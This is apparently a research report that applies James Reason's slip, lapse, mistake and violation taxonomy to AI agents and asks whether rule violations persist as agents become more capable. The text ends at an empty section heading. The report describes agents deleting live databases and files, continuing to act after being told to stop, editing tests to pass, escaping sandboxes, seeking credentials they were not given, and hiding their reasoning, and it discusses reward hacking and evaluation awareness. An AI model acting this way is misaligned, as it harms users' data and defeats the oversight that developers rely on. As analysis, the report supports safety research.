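# Slips and deliberate violations in AI agents as their capability grows

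## Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, and how to tell them apart in an AI agent

Researchers who study human error, a field of psychology and safety engineering, try to explain why trained people do things that go wrong and how organisations can prevent such acts or limit the damage. Much of the field grew out of accidents in aviation, medicine, railways and nuclear power. The British psychologist James Reason developed one of its most influential classifications, which separates failures to carry out a plan correctly from plans that are wrong, and both from deliberate rule-breaking.

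The same distinctions apply to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. Agents sometimes delete the wrong folder, forget an instruction, misjudge a situation or do what their users have forbidden. The results can look identical from outside but may need different remedies. Reason (1995) wrote in *Understanding adverse events* that different types of human error have different mechanisms and need different methods of risk management.

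### Reason's questions

*Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, gives Reason's working definition of an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that misses its goal for reasons other than chance. So a pedestrian struck by falling space debris has made no error. A golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree and onto the green has still not played correctly.

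Reason's classification is a series of questions about intention. The first three come from *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), and the fourth comes from the next chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*.

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error.
2. Did the actions go as planned? If not, the person made a slip (the doing went wrong) or a lapse (memory failed).
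3. Did the plan, carried out as intended, reach its goal? If not, the person made a mistake.
4. Did the person know that a rule forbade the act? If so, the act was a violation, even if everything else went well.

Reason began this line of research after a slip of his own. He was making tea in the early 1970s when his cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. His plan was fine, but the wrong routine took over. His medical examples show how slips, lapses and mistakes differ. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of the intended 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the standard dose of an antibiotic, unaware that kidney disease calls for an adjustment, has made a mistake. Mistakes are harder to detect than slips because the person does what he or she intended, and a bad plan can go unnoticed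 for a long time.

Reason became interested in violations after the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. He describes them as usually deliberate but not malevolent, since the person means to break the rule but not to cause the harm that sometimes follows. They range from habitual corner-cutting to rule-breaking that the job makes nearly unavoidable. In the 1995 paper, he attributes errors to problems in handling information and violations to problems of motivation.

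One accident can involve several of these. At Chernobyl, a slip left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not bring the power back up, but they continued their test and shut down one safety system after another. They knew they were departing from procedure but did not properly understand the reactor's physics, so their violations were also based on a mistake. Reason calls this mixture "mistaken circumvention".

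The class of an error also doesn't show how much damage it will do. Switching on the kettle instead of the toaster and moving the wrong control in a nuclear plant can be the same absent-minded slip. A violation can also be a good decision. When the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, most of those who followed the emergency procedure and gathered in the accommodation area died, while a group of divers ignored it, climbed down and reached a rescue boat.

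### Rasmussen's three levels

Reason combined his questions with a scheme by the Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, Rasmussen (1983) distinguished three levels of performance by how much thought goes into an action.

At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and carries it out smoothly and automatically, as in cycling or handwriting. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, learned from experience or from someone else's instructions. At the knowledge-based level, no stored rule fits, so the person has to state the goal explicitly, work out possible plans from a mental model of the system, and test them in thought or by trial and error. Rasmussen warned that the line between the first two levels is not sharp and shifts with training and attention. A rough test is that people can usually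 report the rules they followed but cannot describe how they kept a bicycle balanced.

Slips and lapses arise at the skill-based level, and mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. People can make rule-based mistakes by misapplying a good rule, as when a GP in a flu epidemic diagnoses a child's meningitis as flu, or by applying a bad one, as when a technician before the Clapham rail disaster habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Failing to apply a good rule can be an error, a violation or both. Knowledge-based mistakes happen in situations nobody foresaw. Rasmussen quotes the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979. One of them told Congress that the staff were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, when the procedure for what was happening had never been written.

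Violations can occur at any of the three levels, since a person can break a rule out of habit, after weighing costs and benefits, or while improvising.

The levels carry over only loosely to a language model, since it has no motor routines. The nearest counterpart to skill-based action is a routine command that the model produces without reasoning first. One of Reason's general principles transfers rather well, at least as an analogy. He argues that when a mental process lacks some of the information it needs, the mind falls back on whatever response is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. We could expect a system trained to continue text in likely ways to fail similarly, for instance by writing the path that such commands usually contain instead of the one the task requires.

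### Agents, tool calls and outcome-based training

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffolding, searches that text for tool calls, which are passages in a fixed format that name a tool, such as a shell, a browser or a database, and state what it should do. The scaffolding runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. This running text, called the agent's context, has a maximum length, which matters for lapses.

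Developers train many agents partly by outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores each final result (for example, by whether a program passes its tests), and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Unless the check also covers the method, a passing result gets the same score whether the model used a permitted method or a forbidden one.

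### One deleted database, four readings

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair the scripts that set up a website's database, and to keep working until the test suite passes. In the opening message, the developer also tells the agent not to delete anything in the live database. Two hours later, the tests pass and the live database is empty. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The agent may have slipped, meaning to clear a temporary copy but writing the wrong path. A case from August 2026 is close to this. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had asked for a script to clean up temporary files. The agent tested whether a safeguard would recognise dangerous targets for deletion, and the test correctly flagged his home directory, so the agent had identified the danger.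 Minutes later, the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable name, which still pointed at the home directory, and deleted the directory.

The second story is a lapse. The prohibition was in the first message, but by the time of the deletion it no longer affected what the agent did. The scaffolding may have cut or summarised the early part of an overlong context, removing the rule from the model's input. Or the rule may still have been there, far back, but the model's output no longer reflected it. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a report by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, that lists context truncation among the priorities for real-time failure detection. The human parallel is what Reason calls forgetting an item in a plan, such as going out without the letter you meant to post.

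The agent may instead have believed that the database was a test copy, which would make the deletion a mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports such a case from a developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a comparison command from Prisma, a database toolkit, and named the live database as the "shadow" database, which Prisma wipes before it replays a project's history of changes. The command reset all 22 tables. According to Antipov, the agent took the live environment for a temporary one. The published details would also fit two other explanations. The agent may have known that the database was live but not that Prisma wipes the shadow database, which would also be a mistake, or it may have simply pasted the wrong address, which would be a slip.

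TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (September 2026) describes a clearer case, in which a developer had explicitly told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of eleven jobs went smoothly. In the last, the agent cleared out an old test environment containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. It did not recognise them as pointers, followed them into the live files and deleted 48,218 of those in under two minutes. The deletion broke the developer's instruction, but on this account the agent did not realise that the instruction applied to its cleanup.

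The agent in the fourth story committed a violation. It could see the prohibition and identified the database correctly, but deleted the database because the tests passed when it was empty. Unlike in the other three stories, the agent got nothing wrong about the task or the environment.

The first and third stories can be hard to tell apart. Reason counts some misidentifications as slips, such as when a train driver sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that spot. For agents, a workable test is whether the plan relied on the false identification. The failure is a mistake if the plan was "clear the test copy, which is this one", and a slip if the plan concerned another database but the command named this one.

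### Evidence that would separate the readings

Investigators can rarely tell from the damage alone which kind of failure occurred. Ezell and colleagues say they would need the complete record of inputs and outputs for the model and each part of the scaffolding, the model's written reasoning, the exact model version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the event. The log is nearly enough on its own to establish whether the rule was still in the context when the agent acted. If the scaffolding had already removed the rule, the failure was not a violation unless the agent had met the rule somewhere else. The log also shows what the tools had returned. A connection message that labelled the database "production" a few steps earlier would weaken the claim that the agent thought it was a test copy.

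An agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is the most direct evidence, but it can mislead. Ezell and colleagues point to an OpenAI agent that planned in its chain of thought to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests. They also cite findings that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. A passage in which the agent mentions the rule and then plans around it is therefore strong evidence of a violation, but the absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence that no violation occurred.

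Internal activations, the numerical states of the model as it processes text, offer a partial check. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from these activations whether the model represents the database as live or disposable. A positive result shows that the model had the information, but not that the information guided the action.

The last kind of evidence is how the agent behaves after a warning. Investigators with access to the same model version can restore the situation just before the deletion and run it many times, changing one thing at a time. The table lists what we would expect under each reading in a clean case.

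| Reading | Log and written reasoning | Internal activations | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The plan names one target, the command another | Database represented as live | A check of the path before the command prevents it |
| Lapse | Rule cut from the context, or never mentioned after the early steps | Little trace of the rule at the moment of deletion | A reminder of the rule just before the step prevents it |
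| Mistake | The plan treats the database as a test copy | Database represented as a test copy | Stating which database is live prevents it |
| Violation | The rule appears and the plan goes around it | Database represented as live, rule also represented | Facts and path checks do not prevent it; a permitted way to pass the tests may |

A reminder of the rule can also stop a violation, because it may make detection seem more likely. The reruns should therefore vary the facts, the reminder and the incentive separately.

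Real incidents seldom come with this much evidence. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her mailbox. The agent had worked correctly on a test account, but on the real one it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop. This may have been a violation, but it would look the same if the commands never reached the running process, or if the model had lost an earlier instruction.

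An agent's apology is also weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model writes it after the fact and can easily make it plausible whether or not it is true. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that in August 2026 an agent that had deleted a developer's profile directory answered "Sorry, typo". The article's headline also describes the tool mistaking the home directory for a temporary backup, which is a different failure from a typing error.

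### What "knowing" means for a language model

These distinctions depend on words such as "intended" and "knew", and whether they apply to a language model is in dispute. One view is that a model's statements about its aims only imitate human text, with no real intention behind them. Another is that a state counts as knowledge, in the sense that matters for safety, if it carries information and steers action in the right way, whatever else it lacks. Ezell and colleagues avoid the dispute by sorting agent errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, which they treat as analytic categories that don't imply a human-like mind.

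*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies failures without considering intention, by the stage of the workflow and the capability involved, which helps an engineer find the part to repair. But an agent that misjudges a rule and an agent that overrides it can fail at the same stage, and a better description of the database would help only the agent that misjudged. In *OntoPret*, Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) use Reason's classes to help machines interpret human co-workers, because a machine should respond differently to a slip and to a deliberate violation.

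From here on, this report therefore uses a working definition based on what an investigator can observe. An agent commits a violation when it breaks a rule that was available to it at the time, and its reasoning or behaviour shows that it took account of the rule. For example, it might mention the rule and proceed anyway, reword a command to get past a filter, or conceal the result. The definition makes no claim about whether the agent is conscious or what it "really" wanted.

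It applies only after the earlier questions, because a violation requires that the act went as planned and that the agent recognised it as the kind of act the rule forbids. Guillemot's agent had clearly taken account of the danger to the home directory, but its deletion was still a slip because the command did not do what the plan required. The agent that followed the junctions had its instruction available and was trying to work within it, but its act was still a mistake.

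The definition will misclassify some cases. An agent that breaks a rule without any sign of having considered it will look like one that forgot or misunderstood the rule, so investigators who have only logs probably undercount violations. The definition may also wrongly count some acts as violations, because a model may mention a rule in its reasoning when the rule had no part in producing the act.

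As AI agents become capable of longer and harder tasks, do their slips and lapses decline while their violations persist or increase? If so, does the total harm the agents cause still fall?

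## The view that more competent agents are also more careful

The most hopeful view is that slips and deliberate violations both decline as agents grow more capable, because the abilities that let an agent finish harder tasks also help it avoid doing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, offers some evidence for this. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly all of the company's measures of safety and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic credits both changes in training and the stronger model's "increased capacity for discernment".

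### Four arguments from competence to care

The simplest argument is that an agent with a better model of its environment can predict more of the side effects of its actions. The agent that wiped a live database in Antipov's report would have predicted the deletion if it had known which database it was naming and what Prisma does to a "shadow" database. A more capable agent may also check its work more. In one of Anthropic's coding evaluations, Mythos Preview consistently read files before editing them, made trial runs before applying changes, and inspected the changes before reporting that it had finished. It scored higher on this kind of verification than the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such checks would catch many slips as well as mistakes.

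Another argument is that an agent that understands instructions better is more likely to infer limits that the user didn't state. A person who asks an agent to free up disk space will rarely add that it should keep the family photographs. Anthropic tested something close to this by giving models impossible requests on a graphical desktop, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. The models were supposed to tell the user about the problem rather than improvise, for example by inventing an email and forwarding that. Mythos Preview improvised substantially less often than two earlier models.

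Inference has limits, though, because the agent may lack the information it needs. The pseudonymous commentator Janus makes a related claim, that a sufficiently intelligent model can tell when a user is up to no good. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi objects that many requests look identical whatever the intention behind them. Similarly, an agent may not be able to tell from a folder itself whether anybody needs it.

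An agent that can do a task honestly also has less need of a shortcut. Suppose that an agent takes shortcuts only when an honest attempt has failed or would fail. Then:

*share of tasks with a shortcut = share where the honest attempt fails × share of those failures where the agent takes a shortcut*

More capable agents fail less often, so they take fewer shortcuts even if they are no more scrupulous than before. This assumes that agents take shortcuts mainly when they are failing at a task, which seems roughly right. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos Preview, it found that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that the task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked the work.

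The remaining argument is that training against unwanted acts works better on a more discerning model. Developers can show a model only a small sample of the acts they want it to avoid, and the model has to generalise to the rest. A crude model shown examples of bad deletions might learn to avoid one particular command, while a more discerning model might learn not to destroy things that other people depend on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* argues that a limited set of these judgements generalises remarkably well because the model has already learned the relevant concepts and the training only has to point to them.

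### Too competent for accidents

Some writers go further and argue that an agent able to cause a catastrophe would be too competent to cause one by accident. They criticise thought experiments in which a superintelligent machine follows an order too literally. In one, a machine asked to maximise human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

In a 2018 essay for Popular Science, *We're told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that such a machine would have to be "so brilliant" that it could rewire brains and "so imbecilic" that it misunderstood a simple request. He argued that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers could not build a superintelligent machine and forget to include them.

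Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls the scenarios logically incoherent. He quotes Bill Hibbard, who made the same objection in 2006 to a story about an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Loosemore also argues that a superintelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, so it would treat its programmers' protests against the dopamine plan as evidence of a fault. In a public debate, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the phrase "fallacy of dumb superintelligence" about a scenario in which an AI eliminates humans to fix climate change.

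We can set out the argument like this:

1. Only a highly competent agent could cause a catastrophe.
2. An agent that competent would foresee the catastrophe and understand that nobody wanted it.
3. An agent that foresees a result and understands that nobody wants it will avoid it.
4. Therefore, an agent able to cause a catastrophe will not cause one by accident.

Premise 1 is doubtful because the damage an agent can do depends on what it controls as well as on its skill. The operators at Chernobyl could destroy the reactor because they were at the controls, however poorly they understood it. An agent with administrator access to a power company's systems might be in a similar position. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) questions the premise for a different reason. It imagines AIs only slightly above human level, whose goals and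 methods people could recognise as dangerous, and argues that the human response might still be inadequate. Those AIs pursue bad goals on purpose, so the scenario isn't an accident, but it suggests that a catastrophe may not require extraordinary competence.

Premise 2 doesn't distinguish between being able to foresee something and foreseeing it at the moment of acting. For example, Guillemot's agent deleted his home directory minutes after correctly flagging it as a dangerous target. The slips James Reason describes occur in skilled, automatic performance, so expertise doesn't eliminate them.

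Researchers at Anthropic took records of real coding sessions, cut them off just before a destructive action, and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there. The model was less likely to do something destructive when it reasoned in writing first, seemingly because this made the risks more salient. It could recognise the danger but didn't always use that ability.

Premise 3 is the weakest step, because an agent can foresee harm without giving it any weight. In the same Popular Science essay, Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He means that a clever machine need not want to dominate us, but it also follows that it need not want to spare us. His point about conflicting goals doesn't answer this objection, because intelligence helps an agent find the best compromise among its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are or how much each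 one counts.

In a passage that Loosemore quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that a machine has no ghost inside it that reads its code and corrects it to match what the programmers meant. Loosemore answers that programmers could add code to check what they intended. He also thinks that only rigid, logic-based designs pose this danger, and that a system that balances many weak constraints at once, as a brain does, would take far more account of context.

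Today's language models are neural networks, much closer to the design that Loosemore favoured, and they interpret requests far more sensibly than the machines in the thought experiments. But they still do things that nobody wanted. Anthropic describes an episode in which Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for credentials that nobody had given it. The model's internal activations suggested that it represented the search as risky. The researchers speculate that its desire to accomplish the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk. That is only a guess about one episode, but we would expect this kind of failure if an agent can foresee a risk without giving it enough weight.

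A defender could drop premise 3 and still keep the literal conclusion, because harm that the agent foresees and goes ahead with is not an accident. But the argument would then rule out only slips, lapses and mistakes, and the agent could still cause the catastrophe through a violation.

### Training for care

The best reply to the objection about weight is that developers train models for care as well as for success, and this training can build on a model's ability to foresee harm. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times after seeing it act recklessly, usually on difficult tasks. All of the most severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and the company considers the final version greatly improved.

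But the same process also rewards success, which can conflict with being careful. To examine this, Anthropic had the final model and its base model, which had learned only to predict text, continue transcripts cut off just before an unwanted act. The final model cheated on tasks and was overeager more often, but concealment and destructive acts were modestly less common. The comparison is rough because the transcripts came from trained models that had misbehaved, which probably makes the final model look worse. Anthropic also cautions that a base model's natural behaviour in such settings is hard to define. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that training makes a model more careful in every respect.

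Training a discerning model to be careful might also teach it only to look careful. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, compares Mythos Preview to a brilliant candidate in imperial China who gets record marks for essays on Confucian ethics. He writes, "Predicting what the examiner wants to see is a capabilities problem." In the same exchange, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, complains that the company retrained the model until the warning signs disappeared and then called it aligned.

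Anthropic's analysis gives some support to the worry that models act more carefully because they suspect they are being tested. In about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. This doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. Some of the evidence of improvement also comes from ordinary work inside the company, where suspicion of a test is a less natural explanation.

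### When the tasks get harder too

The argument that capable agents have less need of shortcuts works for a fixed set of tasks, but people give better agents harder work. Suppose an agent fails at 40 percent of one-hour tasks and takes a shortcut in a tenth of those failures, or 4 percent of all tasks. Its successor fails at only 10 percent of one-hour tasks and takes shortcuts in the same share of failures, so the shortcut rate drops to 1 percent. Users then start giving the successor day-long tasks, its failure rate rises to 40 percent, and the shortcut rate returns to 4 percent. As long as tasks get harder as fast as agents improve, the shortcut rate will fall only if agents become less willing to take shortcuts when they are stuck.

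Some obstacles also have little to do with how difficult the task is. If nobody has granted an agent the access it needs, getting better at the task won't give it permission, though it might help the agent find a way around the restriction.

Impossible tasks can measure willingness to cheat separately from the need to cheat, because honest attempts always fail, however capable the model is. On Anthropic's set of impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview cheated slightly less than all earlier Claude models, both with and without instructions not to cheat. Since the need to cheat was the same for every model, Mythos Preview seems to have become a little less willing to cheat, at least in tests of this kind.

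It is much harder to say whether capability or training was responsible. The earlier versions of Mythos Preview might have helped settle this, since they were already highly capable but lacked some of the most effective training changes. But Anthropic's descriptions of them are mixed. In one passage, Anthropic describes them as less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, which would suggest that capability was already helping. In another, it attributes part of a rise in incidents to "incrementally worse behavior" in them. A cleaner test would be to give a weaker and a stronger model the same training in carefulness and compare the results.

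### What the view predicts

If more competent agents are also more careful, each more capable generation should make fewer execution errors and commit fewer violations per task. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took fewer destructive actions than its predecessors in simulated tests, which fits this prediction. But falling violation rates on a fixed set of tasks are weak evidence for the view, because an agent that fails less often would take fewer shortcuts even if it were no more careful than its predecessor.

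Tasks at the limit of each model's ability are more informative. On these tasks, the rate of violations should fall from one generation to the next if agents are becoming more careful, but stay about the same if they merely need shortcuts less. Any such fall should also show up in ordinary use, where the model has no sign that anyone is testing it.

If capability by itself accounts for much of an agent's carefulness, we should also expect stronger models to commit fewer violations even when their developers put no more effort into training them to be careful. The same amount of that training should improve a stronger model more than a weaker one.

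The "too competent for accidents" argument also implies that an agent's most damaging accidents should decline faster than its trivial ones, because large harms are usually easier to foresee than small ones and there is more reason to avoid them.

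## Two arguments that total harm need not fall

Even if more capable agents make far fewer slips, the total harm they cause could stay the same or rise. The substitution argument is that the training that removes slips also teaches agents to break rules, so violations replace slips. The scope argument is that even if violations also become rarer, each remaining failure does more harm because people give more capable agents harder tasks, wider access and less supervision.

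### How training could trade slips for violations

In a common form of outcome-based training, the model attempts the same task several times. As Li and Shi (2026) explain in *RLVP*, training then compares each attempt's score with the average. It makes the steps of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose an agent must repair a program so that its tests pass, and its instructions forbid editing the tests. Two of eight attempts fail because of a slip, such as saving the repair in the wrong folder, and three fail because the repair is wrong. Two pass with legitimate repairs. In the last attempt, the agent edits the tests until the broken program passes them. The three passing attempts score 1 and the other five score 0, so the average is 0.375. Each pass is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. Training therefore discourages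 the slips, but it encourages editing the tests as much as legitimate repairs, because the score depends only on whether the tests pass.

Now suppose the agent gets a task it can't yet do honestly. Seven attempts fail and one passes because the agent edited the tests. The average reward drops to 0.125 and the shortcut is 0.875 above it, so the shortcut gets a bigger boost than before, and no honest attempt gets any. An agent may therefore learn most of its shortcuts from tasks just beyond its ability.

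When all eight attempts pass, none scores above or below average, and the agent learns nothing from the group. So once an agent passes every time, training on the outcome score does nothing to remove a shortcut it has already learned.

This can happen even if the agent never planned to cheat. It might edit a test by accident the first time, and training would still reinforce the edit. After enough repetition, the agent may keep editing tests even when it can see the rule against it.

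The argument is weaker on slips than it appears, because training discourages only slips that make the task fail. An agent that repairs the program but also deletes an unrelated folder still gets a full score. For example, a check on the script Guillemot had asked for might not have detected the loss of his home directory. The slips that remain after training may therefore be mostly those that do damage outside the task.

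### More ability, more shortcuts to choose from

A clumsy agent that can edit a test file still lacks the skill to break out of a restricted network. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it skip the assigned work. It tried this in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. In other episodes, the model got from a restricted graphical interface to a command shell, or recovered information that had been deliberately hidden from it. A less capable model would have succeeded less often, so training would have had fewer chances to reward these violations.

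*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models that learned to reason through outcome-based training took shortcuts more often as tasks grew more complex and as the models spent more computation on each answer. It also reports that the training signal could directly induce the shortcuts.

Selection can have this effect even without training. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots. The model proposes several actions, a verifier predicts how good each one is, and the robot carries out the one rated highest. On one set of safety tasks with a faulty verifier, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised violations of the safety constraints from 10 to 18 percent. With a perfect verifier, choosing from more candidates cut violations from 10.3 to 4.5 percent across all 60 cases. These robots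 weren't knowingly breaking rules, but the results show that choosing from more actions can increase or reduce violations, depending on the verifier.

### Who makes the substitution argument

In the web page *Risk Decomposition*, Gooen divides the risk of delegating work to AI into accidents, which generally decrease as capability grows, and "defection", which may increase. Gooen estimates that accidents make up about 80 percent of the risk from general language models but only about 40 percent of the risk from agents trained by reinforcement learning.

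Those figures are too weak to rely on. According to *About This Site*, they are only illustrative, Ozzie Gooen wrote the documentation in a few days with substantial help from the AI model Claude, and experts have reviewed little of it. "Defection" is also a broader category than violation, since it includes scheming and collusion between systems. The mechanism Gooen gives, that smarter systems are better at deceiving people and pursuing the wrong goals, also differs from training that rewards shortcuts.

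*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the mechanism more directly. It tested language models in gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of safety. Training on the visible reward reliably increased it but did not improve the hidden measure, and sometimes made it worse. The paper concludes that reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the designers intended) is "a structural consequence" of capable models optimising an imperfect stand-in for the real goal.

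Shen (2026) provides the most direct test in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. Shen built tasks that an agent could complete within the rules, but breaking a rule earned more reward than any permitted strategy. In one, the agent had a set of computing jobs and a limited number of requests it could make to an outside service. Requests beyond the limit broke the stated rule, but they still worked and got more of the jobs done. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, once on the task reward alone and once with a penalty for any violation during the attempt. The table gives results over 48 attempts per condition, where a work score of 1 means all the work was done.

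| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, limited allowance | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done, limited allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the model better at the work, as its results with the larger allowance show, but nearly tripled its violations when the allowance was limited. A developer who measured only completed work would have seen only the improvement.

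This result also weakens the claim that capable agents take fewer shortcuts because they need them less. The model reached the minimum goal in every attempt, before and after training. It broke the rule because extra work earned extra reward, not to rescue a failing task. If an agent can always score higher by doing more, becoming more capable doesn't remove its incentive to break the rule.

The model also committed violations when most of its training tasks did not reward them. With a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks did, it committed violations that beat every permitted strategy in 18.8 percent of attempts, compared with 81.3 percent when all the tasks rewarded them. Longer training on the same mixture raised the figure to 97.9 percent.

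Shen's experiment tests only half of the substitution argument, because it didn't measure whether slips declined. It also counted every breach of a stated rule without establishing that the model had taken account of the rule, so some breaches could be lapses or mistakes under this report's definition. Shen notes that it remains untested whether the effect grows with model size.

### The mountaineering guide

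The scope argument doesn't depend on training rewarding bad behavior. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the model as its best-aligned to date but says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company has released. Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and can follow them to more remote and dangerous places, so the added danger can outweigh the added care.

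Anthropic describes three channels through which greater capability raises the risk.

- **Greater harm per failure.** A simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured test computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. A model that couldn't get out of the computer couldn't have done this.
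- **Methods that are harder to follow.** Abler models often do a task in ways that an ordinary user wouldn't expect, so a casual look reveals less. One early version ran arbitrary code by using a tool meant only for editing files to write into the input of a command shell.
- **Looser oversight.** People can leave an abler model to work alone for longer and give it more powerful tools, so they have less reason to watch it closely. Anthropic's own staff gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and intervened less often.

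Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's capabilities and the new uses people find for it, not to worse inclinations.

The scope argument applies to slips as well as violations. When a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job, it shut down every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. It is unclear from the published account whether the model misjudged its command or ignored the warnings. Either way, it could do that much damage only because it had access to everyone's jobs.

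Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the same model, rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, not a measurement of total harm. It also leaves out honest mistakes, so it can't show how the harm from all failures has changed.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the comparison with a guide is faulty, because climbers choose their mountain and accept the danger, whereas people who depend on AI systems are more like passengers on an aircraft. Their objection is about who accepts the risk and doesn't affect the reasoning about scope. If anything, the passengers' lack of choice makes the problem worse, because a frightened climber can turn down a harder route, but a bank's customers don't decide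 how much access the bank gives its agents.

### The arithmetic of total harm

A simple formula puts both arguments on the same footing:

*harm = tasks × (slip rate × slip severity + violation rate × violation severity)*

The rates are failures per task. Severity is the average harm from one failure, after anyone who notices has stepped in to limit it. A failure that people notice late usually does more damage, so all three of Anthropic's channels can raise severity. The formula leaves out mistakes, which would add a third term of the same form.

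The numbers in the next table are invented. Each row covers 1,000 tasks, and one unit is the harm from an average slip in the first generation.

| | Slip rate | Harm per slip | Violation rate | Harm per violation | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 5% | 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Next generation, substitution | 0.5% | 1 | 0.2% | 50 | 5 + 100 = 105 |
| Next generation, scope | 0.5% | 1 | 0.05% | 200 | 5 + 100 = 105 |

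In the substitution case, slips fall by 90% but violations double, and total harm rises slightly. In the scope case, violations halve but each one does four times the harm, and total harm stays the same. A survey that counted only failures would show a large improvement in both cases.

The two effects can also occur together. If violations doubled and each did four times the harm, total harm would be 405. If wider access made slips, as well as violations, four times as harmful, total harm in the scope case would be 120 instead of 105.

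If the number of tasks stays the same, total harm falls only if harm from slips falls by more than harm from violations rises. Here harm from slips falls by 45 units, so harm from violations has to stay below 95. It reaches 100 in both of the later cases.

If the number of tasks grows, the condition becomes stricter:

*new tasks ÷ old tasks < old harm per task ÷ new harm per task*

An agent that does half as much harm per task, for example, must do fewer than twice as many tasks for total harm to fall. Suppose the next generation in the invented case does 2,000 tasks instead of 1,000. Slips then do 10 units of harm, so violations must do less than 90, which means the harm from violations per task has to fall by more than a tenth. With 10,000 tasks, it has to fall by more than nine-tenths. With 20,000, slips alone do as much harm as all the first generation's failures, so total harm would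 not fall even if the agent never broke a rule.

These results depend heavily on how much of the original harm came from violations, which is half in the table. If a first-generation violation did 10 units of harm instead of 50, the first total would be 60. Doubling the violation rate would then give a total of 25, as would halving the rate and quadrupling the severity. The same changes that left total harm almost unchanged in the table would now cut it by more than half. Neither argument can therefore establish by itself that total harm will rise, because that depends on the real rates and severities.

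### When substitution fails

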